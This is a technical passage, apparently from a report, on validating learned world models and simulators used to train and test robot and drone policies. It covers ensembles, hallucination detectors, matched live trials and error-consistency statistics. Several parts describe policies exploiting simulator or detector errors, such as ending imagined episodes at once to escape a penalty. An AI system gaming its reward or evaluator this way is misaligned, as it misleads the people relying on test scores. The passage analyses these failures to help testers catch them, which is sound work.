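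Eight steps cover only 0.16 seconds, while the policies trained on simulated two-second stretches. Over two seconds, only two of the 18 copies predicted motion more accurately than the original. But error over two seconds did not clearly rank the copies either, and Singh's main tests were inconclusive. All the simulators in this comparison descend from one released model, and Singh does not know why the more accurate copies gave worse policies. The pilot is therefore better evidence of exploitation than the ranking. The ranking does show that low prediction error on recorded motion is a poor reason to trust a policy's simulated score.

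Singh got better results by running the developers' trusted policy inside each simulator and measuring how well it followed its commands. The resulting ranking of the simulators had a correlation of about 0.8 with how well their policies walked. However, the same developers made both the trusted policy and the original simulator. As Singh notes, the check may measure only how much each copy differs from the simulator in which the trusted policy learned to walk. In that case, the good result would come from the shared origin of the policy and the simulator.

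### Ensembles

The standard defence is to use an ensemble of world models that predict the same thing. Where the models disagree, developers assume the prediction is unreliable and subtract a penalty from the reward, so that the policy learns to avoid those situations.

Disagreement reveals only the errors that the members don't share. Suppose each member's error has a standard deviation of σ, and any two members' errors correlate at ρ. For an ensemble of K members,

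typical disagreement = σ√(1 − ρ)

typical error of their average = σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

With five members whose errors are independent (ρ = 0), the average is off by about 0.45σ while the members disagree by σ, so the penalty is conservative. At ρ = 0.9, the average is off by 0.96σ but the members disagree by only 0.32σ, so the disagreement understates the error by a factor of three. Adding members doesn't correct this, because averaging doesn't remove the error they share. The effective size of a pool of encoders has a ceiling for the same reason.

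Suppose the drone team fine-tunes five world models from one video generator that represents nets badly. All five render the netted tank as an ordinary one, so they agree and the disagreement penalty is zero. Training makes this worse, because the penalty pushes the policy out of every region where the models disagree but not out of regions where they share the same error.

The five members of the ensemble in the released ANYmal simulator are output layers on one shared network, so 89 per cent of each member's parameters are shared by all five. Singh found that their disagreement ranked prediction errors well, with a correlation of 0.90 after 100 steps, but greatly understated the size of those errors. Only 4.6 per cent of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68 per cent for a calibrated estimate. Five separately trained networks were twice as well calibrated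 but still greatly understated their errors, perhaps partly because they were trained on the same recording.

Another cause was that the released code feeds the ensemble's average prediction back to all five members at every step, which stops them from drifting apart. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, coverage rose from 4.6 to 33 per cent.

Increasing the penalty does not adequately fix the problem, because no single weight fits the whole run. The factor needed to correct the released ensemble's disagreement grew from 6.6 one step ahead to 31 at 100 steps. Policies can also exploit the penalty itself. In one simulator that Singh trained on 6 million examples, the penalty outweighed any reward for walking, so the policy learned to end the imagined episode immediately, and episodes shrank from 228 steps to 1.

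### Hallucination detectors

Researchers call a generated prediction a hallucination when it looks plausible but departs from what would really happen. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a world model on 200 simulated tasks and found that hallucinations cluster where training data are thin. They propose three warning signals, all computed from the world model itself. One is the residual

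u = ‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖

Here ẑ is the predicted next frame in the tokenizer's compressed code. The signal measures how much ẑ changes when it is decoded into a picture and encoded again. The other two signals measure how much the prediction shifts during the last stages of generating a frame and how much it varies between random seeds.

On about 9,000 held-out sequences, all three signals had a correlation of about 0.80 in absolute value with prediction quality. The residual was also higher on unfamiliar tasks. After scaling for the amount of motion in the scene, it was about 3.8 on ten new tasks and fell to between 1.0 and 1.2 after fine-tuning on 50 episodes of each task from random, expert or human play. A team can use these signals to detect when its world model is handling unfamiliar tasks. Hansen and Wang tested only simulated tasks, so they leave open whether the result holds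 for real robots.

Signals from inside the world model are least able to detect its confident errors. For example, when the tokenizer loses a power line one pixel wide, the line is missing from both the predicted code and the decoded picture. Encoding that picture again gives nearly the same code, so the residual stays low. Similarly, if the generator leaves out the net whatever the random seed, the variation between seeds stays low. Both failures can occur even when the correlation is 0.80 over thousands of sequences, because the correlation does not show which errors the signals miss.

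Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, built a separate detector instead. A frozen image encoder, DINOv3, processes the generated frames, and a small network on top predicts a hallucination score H between 0 and 1. They use it to discount the reward R during training:

R̂ = (1 − αH) · R

where α sets the strength of the discount. They tested the detector on 50 video clips that people had labeled, 18 of them as hallucinated. For a randomly chosen pair of one hallucinated and one sound clip, the detector gave the hallucinated clip the higher score 94 per cent of the time. A measure of image quality managed 31 per cent, worse than guessing, so a sharp picture was no sign of a correct one.

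With α fixed at 0.3, the discount raised the policies' final success rate by 8.0 points on one set of LIBERO tasks and 2.6 on another, but lowered it by 2.4 on the third, where a stronger discount worked better. On a real humanoid robot, the policy succeeded in 17 of 20 trials on one task and 15 of 20 on another, compared with 16 and 13 for a policy trained with an earlier method. These differences could easily be chance.

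The detector takes DINOv3 features of the frames as input, and similarity between DINOv3 features is also one of the four measures that define a hallucination in its training data. Anything that DINOv3 represents badly is therefore missing from both the detector's input and that measure. The other three measures, which compare depth, motion and image quality, may still catch some of it, and the human labels are an independent check.

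A test team most needs to know what else uses the detector's backbone. If the world model uses it, the detector may overlook the same things the generator leaves out. If the policy uses it, the detector may overlook changes to the objects that the policy recognizes badly. The drone team's detector would then give the netless tank a low hallucination score, and the run would keep its full reward. The policy that Chen and colleagues trained, a version of OpenVLA, processes images with two encoders, one of which is DINOv2, the predecessor of the detector's DINOv3. The policy and the detector therefore have encoders from the same family but with different weights. In the medical-imaging study, errors were much less correlated between models from the same family than between models with the same weights.

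When the reward R̂ includes a detector, the policy can also raise R̂ by finding runs that the detector wrongly approves. A detector that did well on ordinary generated clips may do worse on clips from a policy trained against it, so the team needs human labels on runs from the final policy to check the detector.

### Short runs, early stopping and new data

Errors build up as a world model makes predictions from its own earlier predictions, so many developers keep simulated training runs short. *Dream-MPC (2026)* found little difference between predicted and actual returns on one simulated balancing task. It attributes this to a short prediction horizon and to replanning at every step, which lets actual observations correct the errors. According to *World Models for Embodied Intelligence (2026)*, a method called WoVR also limits error buildup by starting its imagined runs from intermediate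 frames of a task. These methods limit drift during training, but the final test has to cover a whole mission, where the simulator's errors can accumulate again.

*World Models for Embodied Intelligence* points out that a strict filter on the imagined data discards useful experience, while a loose one admits states that the model cannot predict.

Stopping early requires a signal that shows when to stop. In Kieto's game, the simulated measures gave no such signal, and lowering the learning rate did not change how many updates the collapse took. A penalty for moving far from the best policy so far, as judged in real games, did work. Kieto combined this penalty with continual retraining of the world model on the policy's newest real games. The final policy won 70.2 per cent of 600 held-out games, up from 33.7 per cent before the combined method, though only from one of the two starting sides.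 No policy, including the opponent's own, won from the other side. Retraining the world model accounted for about 9 percentage points of the gain.

Adding failures to the training data also helps, and Xu and colleagues found that the kind of failure matters. They fine-tuned their world model on altered demonstrations with verified outcomes, including failures and successes from the same starting point. The model's rate of optimistic predictions about failing actions fell from 80 per cent to between 30 and 43. On a physical robot arm, a similar repair reduced the rate from 90 to 33 per cent. Training on failures from the policy's own fresh runs did much less to separate the scores of good and bad actions, probably because those failures don't show what a different action would have done from the same starting point.

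The repair also raised the share of successful runs that the model rated as failures, from 31 to 38 per cent. On another set of tasks, the model rated only 2.5 per cent of failures as successes, but it rated 99 per cent of successes as failures. A team should therefore ask for both rates, since a simulator that predicted failure for every run would make no optimistic errors.

### A simulator held out from training

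The best-of-20 example suggests testing the winner in a simulator that played no part in training or selection. The amount of score inflation this removes depends on ρ, the correlation between the two simulators' errors. The team needs a lineage list comparing the two simulators to judge whether ρ is likely to be low.

Even a hand-built simulator can share a source of error with a learned one. Singh's physics simulation used no learned dynamics, but Singh set its friction and other constants to match the recording used to train the rebuilt simulators, so a peculiarity of that recording could have affected both.

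Retesting the winning policy once isn't enough to estimate ρ, the correlation between the two simulators' errors. The policy's score in the second simulator would average 70 with a standard deviation of 5 points if the errors were independent, and 77.5 with a standard deviation of 3 if they were correlated at 0.8, so a score of 76 would be unsurprising either way. Testing all 20 policies in both simulators gives more information, but the scores can agree because both simulators measure real skill or because both make the same mistakes. Testing several systems in each of several simulators can help separate these explanations, and live trials can measure the real success rate.

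A held-out simulator becomes a less reliable test each time developers change the policy in response to its results, because they start selecting policies that exploit its errors too. Kieto's final policy won 74 per cent of the real games used to choose it and 70 per cent of those that were not. A team with only one held-out simulator should save it for the final version of the policy and record every use.

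The drone's lineage list therefore needs another row for any trained policy, naming every simulator in which the supplier trained or compared versions of the policy, how many versions it tried, and how often it went back to each simulator. Parentage tests cannot recover this information, because a policy contains no weights from the simulator that shaped it. If the supplier used the government's own test simulator to pick the winning version, the government is in the same position as the team that measured 79 per cent success for a policy that succeeds 70 per cent of the time.

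## Checking simulated passes against matched live trials

The lineage list predicts where the generator and the detector are likely to err together. To find out whether they do, the drone team has to run the detector in the same conditions live and in simulation, and count how often it fails live but passes in simulation. The team can make only a few dozen flights, so it flies in the conditions where the list suggests shared errors are most likely.

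### Choosing the conditions

The team can turn most rows of the netting list into a scene to fly over. The generator and the detector learned about nets from the same 20 photographs of one kind of net, so the team borrows other kinds. Both networks may lose fine mesh at their resolution, so some trials use fine mesh at long range. The written assumptions are that nets are green and hang over parked vehicles, so the team puts tan nets on a few vehicles and drives a few of the netted vehicles.

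Before the first flight, the team writes down what it expects in each condition and how it will judge the outcome. Dolgov (2026), in *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, did this for every experiment added after peer review of a study on spacecraft images. Applying five of these decision rules weakened or qualified a claim in the earlier version.

Trials aimed at suspected weaknesses will overstate how often the detector fails on an ordinary mission. To estimate that rate, the team needs to draw conditions at random from those the drone will meet. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) sample robot setups this way, build a simulated copy of each, and run a random subset live as well. They use the paired results to correct the simulated success rate. The drone team can run both kinds of trial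 as long as it does not pool the results.

### Flying and simulating the same scene

For tabletop robots, *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) describes setting up the simulated scene first, then overlaying it on the live camera feed so that an operator can move the real objects until they line up. The drone team can't control the sunlight, so it does better to fly first, log the light, the net and the positions of the vehicles and the camera, and then use the generator to recreate that scene. If the system under test is a detector, the team can compare its live and simulated results frame by frame. A policy's actions depend on its observations, so its live and simulated runs diverge after the first difference, and only their starting conditions match.

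The live result should come from surveyed vehicle positions, because a learned judge with the same blind spots as the detector would also pass a flight in which the detector missed a vehicle. Where only video exists, people need to check even the cases where automatic judges agree. Zhang and colleagues had two AI models label their robot videos. The models agreed on 90.1 per cent, and an expert settled the rest. In a random audit, the agreed labels matched human judgment 97 per cent of the time.

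Outcomes also vary by chance. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) reports replays of simulated robot episodes from the same random seeds. In a task where a robot puts a can in a basket, 9 of the 13 episodes listed for the first round and 8 of the 11 listed for the second ended differently from the recording. The drone team should therefore repeat some flights, run each generated scene with several seeds, and decide in advance which run to put in the table.

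### The two-by-two table

Suppose the team completes 60 matched trials. The detector fails in 12 of the live flights, and the simulator reproduces 3 of those failures. It also produces 3 failures that did not occur in the matching live flights.

| | Passes in simulation | Fails in simulation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Passes live** | 45 | 3 | 48 |
| **Fails live** | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| **Total** | 54 | 6 | 60 |

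The simulated and live results agree in 48 of the 60 trials (80 per cent), but 9 of the 12 live failures (75 per cent) are hidden failures. The exact 95 per cent interval for that share is wide, from about 43 to 95 per cent, because the estimate rests on only 12 failures. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) points out that such intervals assume independent cases and are too narrow for repeated measurements of the same subject. For example, 60 frames from six passes over one tank would not count as 60 independent trials.

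Some of the 9 hidden failures may be due to chance. Suppose the team flies all 60 trials again, and 3 of the 12 failures don't recur while 3 new ones appear. Even a perfect simulator would then miss about 3 of the 12, so the team should compare the 9 hidden failures with 3, not with zero.

The hidden share estimates how often the simulator has a masking defect where the system is weak. If defects and weaknesses were independent, defects would be equally common where the detector does well. To check, people can look for missing nets in all 60 generated scenes. Suppose the net is missing from the 9 scenes with hidden failures and from 9 of the 48 scenes in which the detector passed live. The defect rate is then 75 per cent in the 12 scenes where the detector failed live and 19 per cent in the others, and the correlation r between defect and weakness is about 0.49. This estimates the correlation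 directly, which the lineage list could not do, but it applies only to the conditions the team chose and doesn't identify the cause.

### Error consistency

The 80 per cent agreement is no better than that of a simulator that passes everything, which would match the 48 live passes among the 60 flights and miss all 12 failures. Such a simulator's agreement rises as failures become rarer. With a live failure rate of 5 per cent, it would agree 95 per cent of the time.

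Error consistency, the measure that Goel and colleagues extended to language models, corrects for this by discounting the agreement expected by chance. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced it by applying Cohen's kappa to whether two classifiers are right or wrong on the same images. In the drone example, the simulated and live results agree in 80 per cent of trials. The detector passes 80 per cent of the live trials and 90 per cent of the simulated ones, so unrelated results would agree in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74 per cent of trials. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.23. It would be 0 for the simulator that passes everything and 1 for a simulator that matched every flight.

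The team wants high error consistency between simulated and live results, but high error consistency between a detector and its judge suggests that they share blind spots. Geirhos and colleagues found that image networks, whatever their architecture, made errors more consistent with one another's than people did, while the errors of networks and people agreed little more than chance would predict. This is another reason to have people label the flights.

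Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, relate kappa to copying. If the simulator copies the live result in some share of trials and otherwise draws a pass or a fail independently of it, kappa is that share multiplied by a factor that depends on the two pass rates. For the drone team's table, the factor is 0.32/0.26, or about 1.23, and the table is what one would expect if the simulator copied the live result in about 19 per cent of trials and otherwise passed the detector 92 per cent of the time. The factor is 1 when the system passes half of its live trials, so conditions hard enough to bring the live pass rate near half also make kappa easier to interpret.

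Kappa has three weaknesses that matter here:

- **Limited range.** When two pass rates differ, kappa cannot reach 1. The drone simulator fails the detector 6 times and so cannot match 12 live failures, which caps kappa at about 0.62.
- **Noise.** An approximate 95 per cent interval for the value of 0.23 runs from −0.07 to 0.53. Klein and colleagues found that even 400 trials leave an interval about 0.2 wide. Estimates from few trials also tend to be too low when nearly every trial is a pass, because kappa is zero whenever one side never fails.
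- **Symmetry.** Kappa treats hidden and spurious failures alike. If the table had 3 hidden failures and 9 spurious ones, kappa would still be 0.23, but the simulator would have hidden 3 of 6 live failures instead of 9 of 12.

The team should therefore report the hidden share, its interval and the full table, with kappa as a supplement.

### How many live trials

The precision of the hidden share depends on the number of live failures. The standard sample-size formula, which *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) uses for a similar purpose, is

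n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / ε²

where p is the share being estimated and ε is the margin of error. For a hidden share of 75 per cent and a margin of 10 percentage points, the team needs about 72 live failures. The number of flights that would produce them, on average, depends on how often the detector fails.

| Live failure rate | Flights for 12 failures | Flights for 72 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60 | 360 |
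| 5% | 240 | 1,440 |
| 1% | 1,200 | 7,200 |
| 0.1% | 12,000 | 72,000 |

These figures are averages. With a 20 per cent failure rate, the team would have only a slightly better than even chance of seeing at least 12 failures in 60 flights, and would need about 90 flights to raise that chance to 95 per cent.

Finding out whether the simulator hides failures takes far fewer flights than estimating the share it hides. If it hides half of them, five live failures have a 97 per cent chance of including at least one hidden failure. A team that flies 40 ordinary missions and sees two failures, both hidden, knows that the problem exists, but the 95 per cent interval for the hidden share runs from 16 to 100 per cent. Flying in hard conditions is the most efficient way to get more failures, and for a system that fails once in a thousand missions it may be the only practical one.

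### Why rankings and correlations miss the problem

The usual evidence for a simulator is the correlation between its scores and real ones, which is 0.84 in X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026). *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* and *SimFoundry* (2026) supplement the Pearson correlation with the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, which measures how badly a simulator misranks policies. For each policy i, one finds every policy j that the simulator places on the wrong side of it, and takes the largest difference between their real success rates x:

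MMRV = (1/N) Σ_i max_j |x_i − x_j| · [1 if simulation and reality order i and j differently, otherwise 0]

MMRV is 0 when the simulator ranks the policies in the same order as the live trials. Both measures suit choosing between policies, because overrating every policy equally doesn't affect that choice.

Neither measure compares individual cases. In the first section's example of five detectors, the simulator did not reproduce their failures under netting, but the correlation was still 1. MMRV would be 0, because the simulator ranked the five correctly. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a learned simulator for surgical robots, adds the mean bias error, the average of simulated minus real success rates. In the five-detector example, it would be only 3 percentage points, because only one scene in twenty has netting.

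MMRV can also make a large error look small, because it weights ranking mistakes by the real difference between policies. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) reports that a simulator ranked two robot policies correctly in 8 of 9 comparisons. In the ninth, the policies succeeded in 40 and 35 per cent of real trials but 37.5 and 73.75 per cent of simulated ones. The MMRV for that comparison is only 0.05, although the simulator overestimated one policy's success rate by almost 39 percentage points.

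There is some evidence that simulators that rank policies more accurately also reproduce their failures more realistically. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares five robot policies on real robots and in three conventional simulators under four kinds of change, such as different lighting or unfamiliar objects. On real robots, unfamiliar objects did the most damage. The simulator with the best rankings reproduced this result, but in another, layout changes did the most damage and unfamiliar objects did fairly little. This evidence is limited to three simulators and only five real runs for each combination of policy, task and kind of change.

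Comparing results condition by condition is better than comparing overall rates, but a loose test can still hide a large gap. *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation* (2026) uses 20 real and 20 simulated trials per condition, and treats a condition as consistent with reality if the interval for the difference between their average scores includes zero. By that rule, a simulator in which a drone passed 14 of 20 trials would be consistent with a drone passing 10 of 20 live trials, since the interval would run from about −10 to +50 percentage points.

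### How and when policies fail

In WorldFailBench, Zhang and colleagues tested whether seven world models reproduce the way policies fail. They compared each world model with a reference, using the same task, policy and starting conditions. In the main results, the reference was a conventional simulator. They also ran the reference twice to see how closely a perfect simulator could match it. Across five policies, the success rates of the two reference runs correlated at 0.942, and the rates of failure at each stage of a task correlated at 0.903.

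The best world model had a correlation of 0.597 for success rate but 0.052 for stage of failure. In a task of sorting blocks by size, one policy failed in 66 per cent of reference runs while grasping the smallest block and in 16 per cent while placing it. In one world model, those figures were 6 and 46 per cent. The policy usually fails in both settings, so a comparison of success rates would look fairly good, but a developer relying on the world model would work on the wrong skill. Zhang and colleagues also separated planning failures, such as choosing the wrong object, from failures to carry out the right step. The world models' rates for each kind were off by 16 to 34 percentage points on average, while the two reference runs differed by 6 points.

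The clearest hidden failures appeared when conditions changed. Turning a bottle from −60 to −80 degrees cut one policy's success rate in the reference from 100 per cent to zero. Four of the seven world models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of 20 percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues selected such pairs of conditions using ten runs each, then measured the reference again with fresh seeds. A pair chosen for its large drop will usually show a smaller one when repeated, just as the best of 20 policies will usually score lower when retested. If the drone team builds its list of hard conditions from flights that happened to fail, it should also retest those conditions with new flights.

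The team also has to check why the detector failed in the three trials where it failed both live and in simulation. If it missed one of those tanks in simulation because of glare that was absent from the live trial, the simulator did not reproduce the weakness. Reclassifying that trial raises the hidden share to 10 out of 12, or 83 per cent.

### Spacecraft on synthetic and real images

Dolgov's spacecraft study shows what testers can miss without live data. The task is to estimate a satellite's position and orientation from one image. The SPEED+ benchmark provides computer-generated training images and about 9,500 real photographs of a satellite mock-up. Some photographs show the mock-up under diffuse light, and the others show it under a lamp that imitates harsh sunlight.

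Dolgov used only synthetic images to adapt a network pretrained on ordinary photographs. The network's average orientation error was 0.32 radians (about 18 degrees) on held-out synthetic images. On the real photographs, it was 1.17 radians (67 degrees) in diffuse light and 1.53 radians (88 degrees) in harsh light. Random guessing would give an average error of about 2.21 radians (126 degrees). Distances to the satellite follow the same distribution in all three sets, so the difference comes from appearance.

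With the pretrained layers frozen, more data and better features reduced the synthetic error from 1.65 to 1.03 radians, but the error in harsh light only fell from 2.04 to 1.99. The synthetic tests did not reveal this problem.

The network's confidence did not reveal its errors on real photographs either. Dolgov set a range around each estimate that should contain the true orientation 90 per cent of the time. The ranges did so on synthetic images, but on real photographs they contained it in 21 to 27 per cent of cases in diffuse light and 9 to 13 per cent in harsh light. *Mind the Gap!* proposes repeating only the uncertain simulated passes in the field, which would have missed most of these failures.

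The SPEED+ images come from a hand-written renderer, not a learned one, so a shared backbone cannot explain the result. The renderer leaves out the sharp reflections of foil and metal under harsh light, so the network doesn't learn to handle them and the synthetic test doesn't include them. Training a network on a simulator's output is enough to give it a weakness that tests in the same simulator don't detect.

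Dolgov tried to compensate by varying the brightness, blur and glare of the training images, based on a guess at how the renderer was wrong. This reduced the error in diffuse light from 1.17 to 0.99 radians, with an improvement on all three random seeds, but had no clear effect in harsh light.

The study is limited as evidence about hidden failures because it covers one simple network, and stronger published methods lose much less on real photographs. The synthetic and real images are also not matched one by one, so they show the size of the gap but cannot be used to fill in a two-by-two table.

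### Other explanations for the result

Some scenes are hard for every model. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compares language models on questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. Across 105 pairs of models, the average correlation between the two models' errors on the same questions was 0.83, or about 0.65 with measures less sensitive to extreme values. Pairs from the same family did not have detectably more similar errors than other pairs.

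The detector may miss netted tanks because they are hard for any detector to find. The team can test this without more flights by running a few detectors of unrelated origin on the recordings. If they miss the same tanks, general difficulty probably explains the detector's weakness. It does not explain why the generator left out the net, and the nine failures do not show up in the simulated passes either way.

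Kappa depends on what counts as chance. The usual formula treats all 60 trials as equally hard. Suppose that 20 of them were at long range and 40 at short range, with these results:

| | Long range | Short range |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 20 | 40 |
| Live failures | 10 | 2 |
| Simulated failures | 6 | 0 |
| Failures in both | 3 | 0 |

The totals are the same as before, and kappa for all 60 trials is still 0.23. Within each range, kappa is exactly 0. The simulator correctly shows that long range is harder, but at a given range, the detector's result in a simulated trial does not help predict its result in the matching flight.

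Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, found the same effect in the language-model data that Kim and colleagues had used. Once they allowed questions to differ in difficulty, much of the excess agreement between models disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. This weakens but doesn't refute the earlier evidence that models from different companies share errors, because a question's difficulty has to be estimated from the models' own answers.

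In another experiment, Jo and colleagues trained 57 models to predict people's incomes, 40 of them random forests, which combine many decision trees. When they estimated difficulty from the random forests alone, those models did not appear to share errors. The shared errors became visible only after they added models of other kinds. Similarly, a drone team that rated the difficulty of its scenes with five detectors built on backbone A would count scenes with netted tanks as hard and miss the detectors' shared weakness.

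Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement, so the team should choose its baseline before seeing the results and report kappa with and without an adjustment for difficulty.

Imperfect matching can also create hidden failures. If a gust shook the camera during a flight but not in the simulated copy, the detector may fail live for a reason unrelated to the generator's nets. Rankings of policies are less sensitive to such differences. In *A Practical Recipe*, replacing the object the robot had to pick up changed the success rates but not the order of the policies. In a case-by-case comparison, however, a mismatch can change the result of an individual trial, so the team should log each known mismatch, correct the simulated scene where it can, and check whether leaving out the badly matched trials changes the hidden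 share.

The live trials may also resemble data on which the generator or the detector has already trained, so validation data must be kept separate. If the team flew at the army range that supplied the 20 photographs of nets, and used the same net, the detector would probably find most tanks and the generator would draw the net correctly, so the trials would reveal few hidden failures. Familiar conditions can have a large effect. X Square Robot found that its strongest policy succeeded in 53.9 per cent of runs in familiar simulated setups and 34.3 per cent in unfamiliar ones. The team therefore needs a different site and different nets, and new flights if it later uses these 60 to improve the generator.

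## Swapping generators and systems to isolate a shared origin

A team that can't afford enough live flights can still test whether its generator and detector share errors. It needs a second generator and a second detector, chosen so that only one of the four possible pairings has a shared origin. If that origin inflates scores, it should do so only in that pairing.

In the netting case, detector 1 and the related generator both contain backbone A. Detector 2 and the separate generator share nothing on the lineage list with each other or with the related pair. The team requests the same scenes from both generators, runs both detectors on all the pictures, and gets these success rates:

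| | Related generator | Separate generator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detector 1** | 95% | 87% | 8 points |
| **Detector 2** | 88% | 88% | 0 points |

Detector 1 gained 8 points with the related generator, while detector 2's score did not change. If the related generator simply drew easier scenes, detector 2 should have improved too. The difference between the two changes is 8 − 0 = 8 points. Statisticians call this an interaction, the part of a result that depends on the pairing and not on the detector or the generator alone.

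### Why the live success rates cancel

Write each simulated score as the detector's live success rate L plus an error e, with R for the related generator and S for the separate one. The interaction is then

[(L₁ + e₁R) − (L₁ + e₁S)] − [(L₂ + e₂R) − (L₂ + e₂S)] = (e₁R − e₁S) − (e₂R − e₂S)

The live rates cancel, so the team can calculate the interaction without any flights. An error that raises both detectors' scores equally in one generator also cancels, as does one that raises one detector's score equally in both generators.

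The design needs many simulated runs because the interaction combines the noise in four success rates. For an interaction of 8 points, the 95 per cent interval is about zero to 16 with 200 scenes per pairing, and about 4 to 12 with 1,000. Simulated runs take fairly little computing. *RoboWorld* reports that repeating a real-world benchmark of eight robot policies in its simulator took 100 hours on one high-end processor. Ma and colleagues cite 100 hours of human work for 2,500 trials on real robots.

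### What the interaction leaves undetermined

Many combinations of live rates fit the same four scores. The table shows three of them, with errors in percentage points.

| Live rate, detector 1 | Live rate, detector 2 | Error for detector 1, related generator | Error for detector 1, separate generator | Error for detector 2, either generator | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | 88% | +8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
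| 95% | 88% | 0 | −8 | 0 | 8 |
| 60% | 61% | +35 | +27 | +27 | 8 |

In the top row, the related generator hides failures of detector 1, as the team suspected. In the middle row, the related generator is accurate and the separate one is wrong, perhaps because it gives painted metal an unnatural texture that confuses detector 1 but not detector 2. The interaction is the same in both cases, so the team can't tell from it which generator is faulty.

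In the bottom row, the worst case, all four models learned from web photographs, in which nets are rare. The generators leave out most of the nets, and the detectors miss most of the netted tanks in the field. Every simulated score is at least 27 points too high, but the interaction includes only the extra 8 points in the related pairing.

An interaction of zero can be equally misleading. If both generators leave out the net and only detector 1 misses netted tanks, detector 1's score is too high by the same amount with both generators, so the error cancels out of the interaction. A learned judge's leniency toward detector 1 also cancels if the same judge scores all four pairings and has the same blind spot as detector 1. The team can check for the judge's blind spot by keeping the generator fixed and swapping judges.

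### Interactions without a shared origin

A pairing can have an unusual score for reasons unrelated to lineage. If the related generator halves every detector's failure rate, a detector that succeeds in 80 per cent of scenes in the separate generator rises to 90, and one that succeeds in 96 per cent rises to 98. The interaction is again 8 points, but only because the weaker detector had more room to improve. The team can reduce this problem by choosing detectors with similar scores in the separate generator, like the 87 and 88 per cent above.

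Published experiments that run several policies in several world models suggest that errors often depend on competence. In *Inertial Video World Models*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran four versions of the robot policy RT-1 in five world models. In each world model, each policy tried 18 times to open a drawer and 18 times to close one, for 720 runs in total. After the first image, the policies saw only generated frames, and people judged whether the drawer ended up in the right position.

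The average error ranged from 15.1 percentage points, for the world model that Gao and colleagues had built, to 42.1 for the least accurate. Even the most accurate one compressed the differences between policies:

| Policy | Real success rate | Rate in the most accurate world model | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin | 0% | 13.9% | +13.9 |
| RT-1-X | 63.0% | 55.6% | −7.4 |
| RT-1 15% | 79.7% | 58.3% | −21.4 |
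| Converged | 87.1% | 69.4% | −17.7 |

If a tester ran the weakest and strongest of these policies in both this world model and a perfect one, the interaction would be about 32 points, even though both policies are versions of RT-1. The individual errors are uncertain because the real rates come from separate physical trials and each simulated rate is based on only 36 runs.

This crossing also has the blind spot described in the bottom row of the earlier table. RT-1 is the name of both a policy and the collection of robot recordings it was trained on, and all five world models learned from parts of that collection. If the recordings lack some condition, all twenty pairings may share the resulting error, and comparing them would not reveal it.

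In *PrimeSim*, one world model made larger errors on stronger versions of a policy. The study ran eight versions from the same 300 starting positions in two world models and in LIBERO, which served as the reference. The study's own world model, also called PrimeSim, ranked all eight correctly and was never off by more than 7.0 points. The comparison model underrated the three strongest versions by 12 to 18 points. Its average error across all eight was 8.3 points, which implies an average of only about 4.7 points on the other five.

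Both world models started from the weights of the same public video generator, Wan2.2, so its defects could appear in both and cancel in any comparison between them. The study also used the same learned judge for both, so the judge's errors may cancel too.

Zhang and colleagues found large interactions between policy and world model even among policies that differed only in how much data they were fine-tuned on. They measured how far each world model misjudged the frequency of planning and execution failures. For a policy fine-tuned on the full dataset, the average error was 18.2 points in the DreamDojo world model and 26.7 in another, BWM. For the same policy fine-tuned on a fifth of the data, the error rose to 30.3 in DreamDojo and fell to 17.6 in BWM. The interaction is 21 points, and lineage is unlikely to explain it because the policies have the same backbone.

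Agreement with the reference can also depend on which policies are tested. *BWM* (2026) reports correlations with a conventional simulator of 0.986 for a world model called Ctrl-World and 0.978 for BWM, across five versions of one policy. Zhang and colleagues tested both world models on the same simulator's tasks, using three versions of that policy and two other policies, and found correlations of 0.173 and 0.039 respectively. The mix of policies may explain part of this drop, but the studies also used different judges, and Zhang and colleagues calculated the correlation within each task before averaging.

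A generator's settings also affect how well its results match real ones. Scardecchia and Yang (2026), in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, ran three policies on 17 robot tasks in five world models and compared the results with real success rates. For one world model, the correlation with real results fell from 0.51 to 0.21 when it refined each frame in two steps instead of ten. A drone team that runs its separate generator at a faster setting to save time could mistake the loss of quality for an effect of lineage.

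The team therefore needs a baseline for its 8-point result. It can run several detectors of each origin in both generators and calculate the interaction for every pair of unrelated detectors. If those interactions range from −6 to 6 points, an 8-point result is only weak evidence of a shared error. If they stay between −2 and 2 points, and most detectors built on backbone A gain about 8 points in the related generator, the shared backbone is a much more likely cause.

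None of these crossings grouped its generator-system pairs by whether the two shared an origin. PrimeSim comes closest in a separate experiment, where it trained a policy inside its world model for 200 steps of reinforcement learning. That policy and the simulator shared an origin but not weights.

| | In PrimeSim | In LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy trained in PrimeSim** | 71.9% | 73.2% |
| **Same policy before that training** | 60.1% | 61.7% |

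The interaction is (71.9 − 73.2) − (60.1 − 61.7) = 0.3 points, so there is no sign that the policy had learned to exploit PrimeSim's errors. This is only mildly reassuring, because the training was deliberately short. The interaction also has a margin of error of about 11 points either way if each rate rests on 300 runs, as in the earlier experiment.

### Other ways to break the dependence

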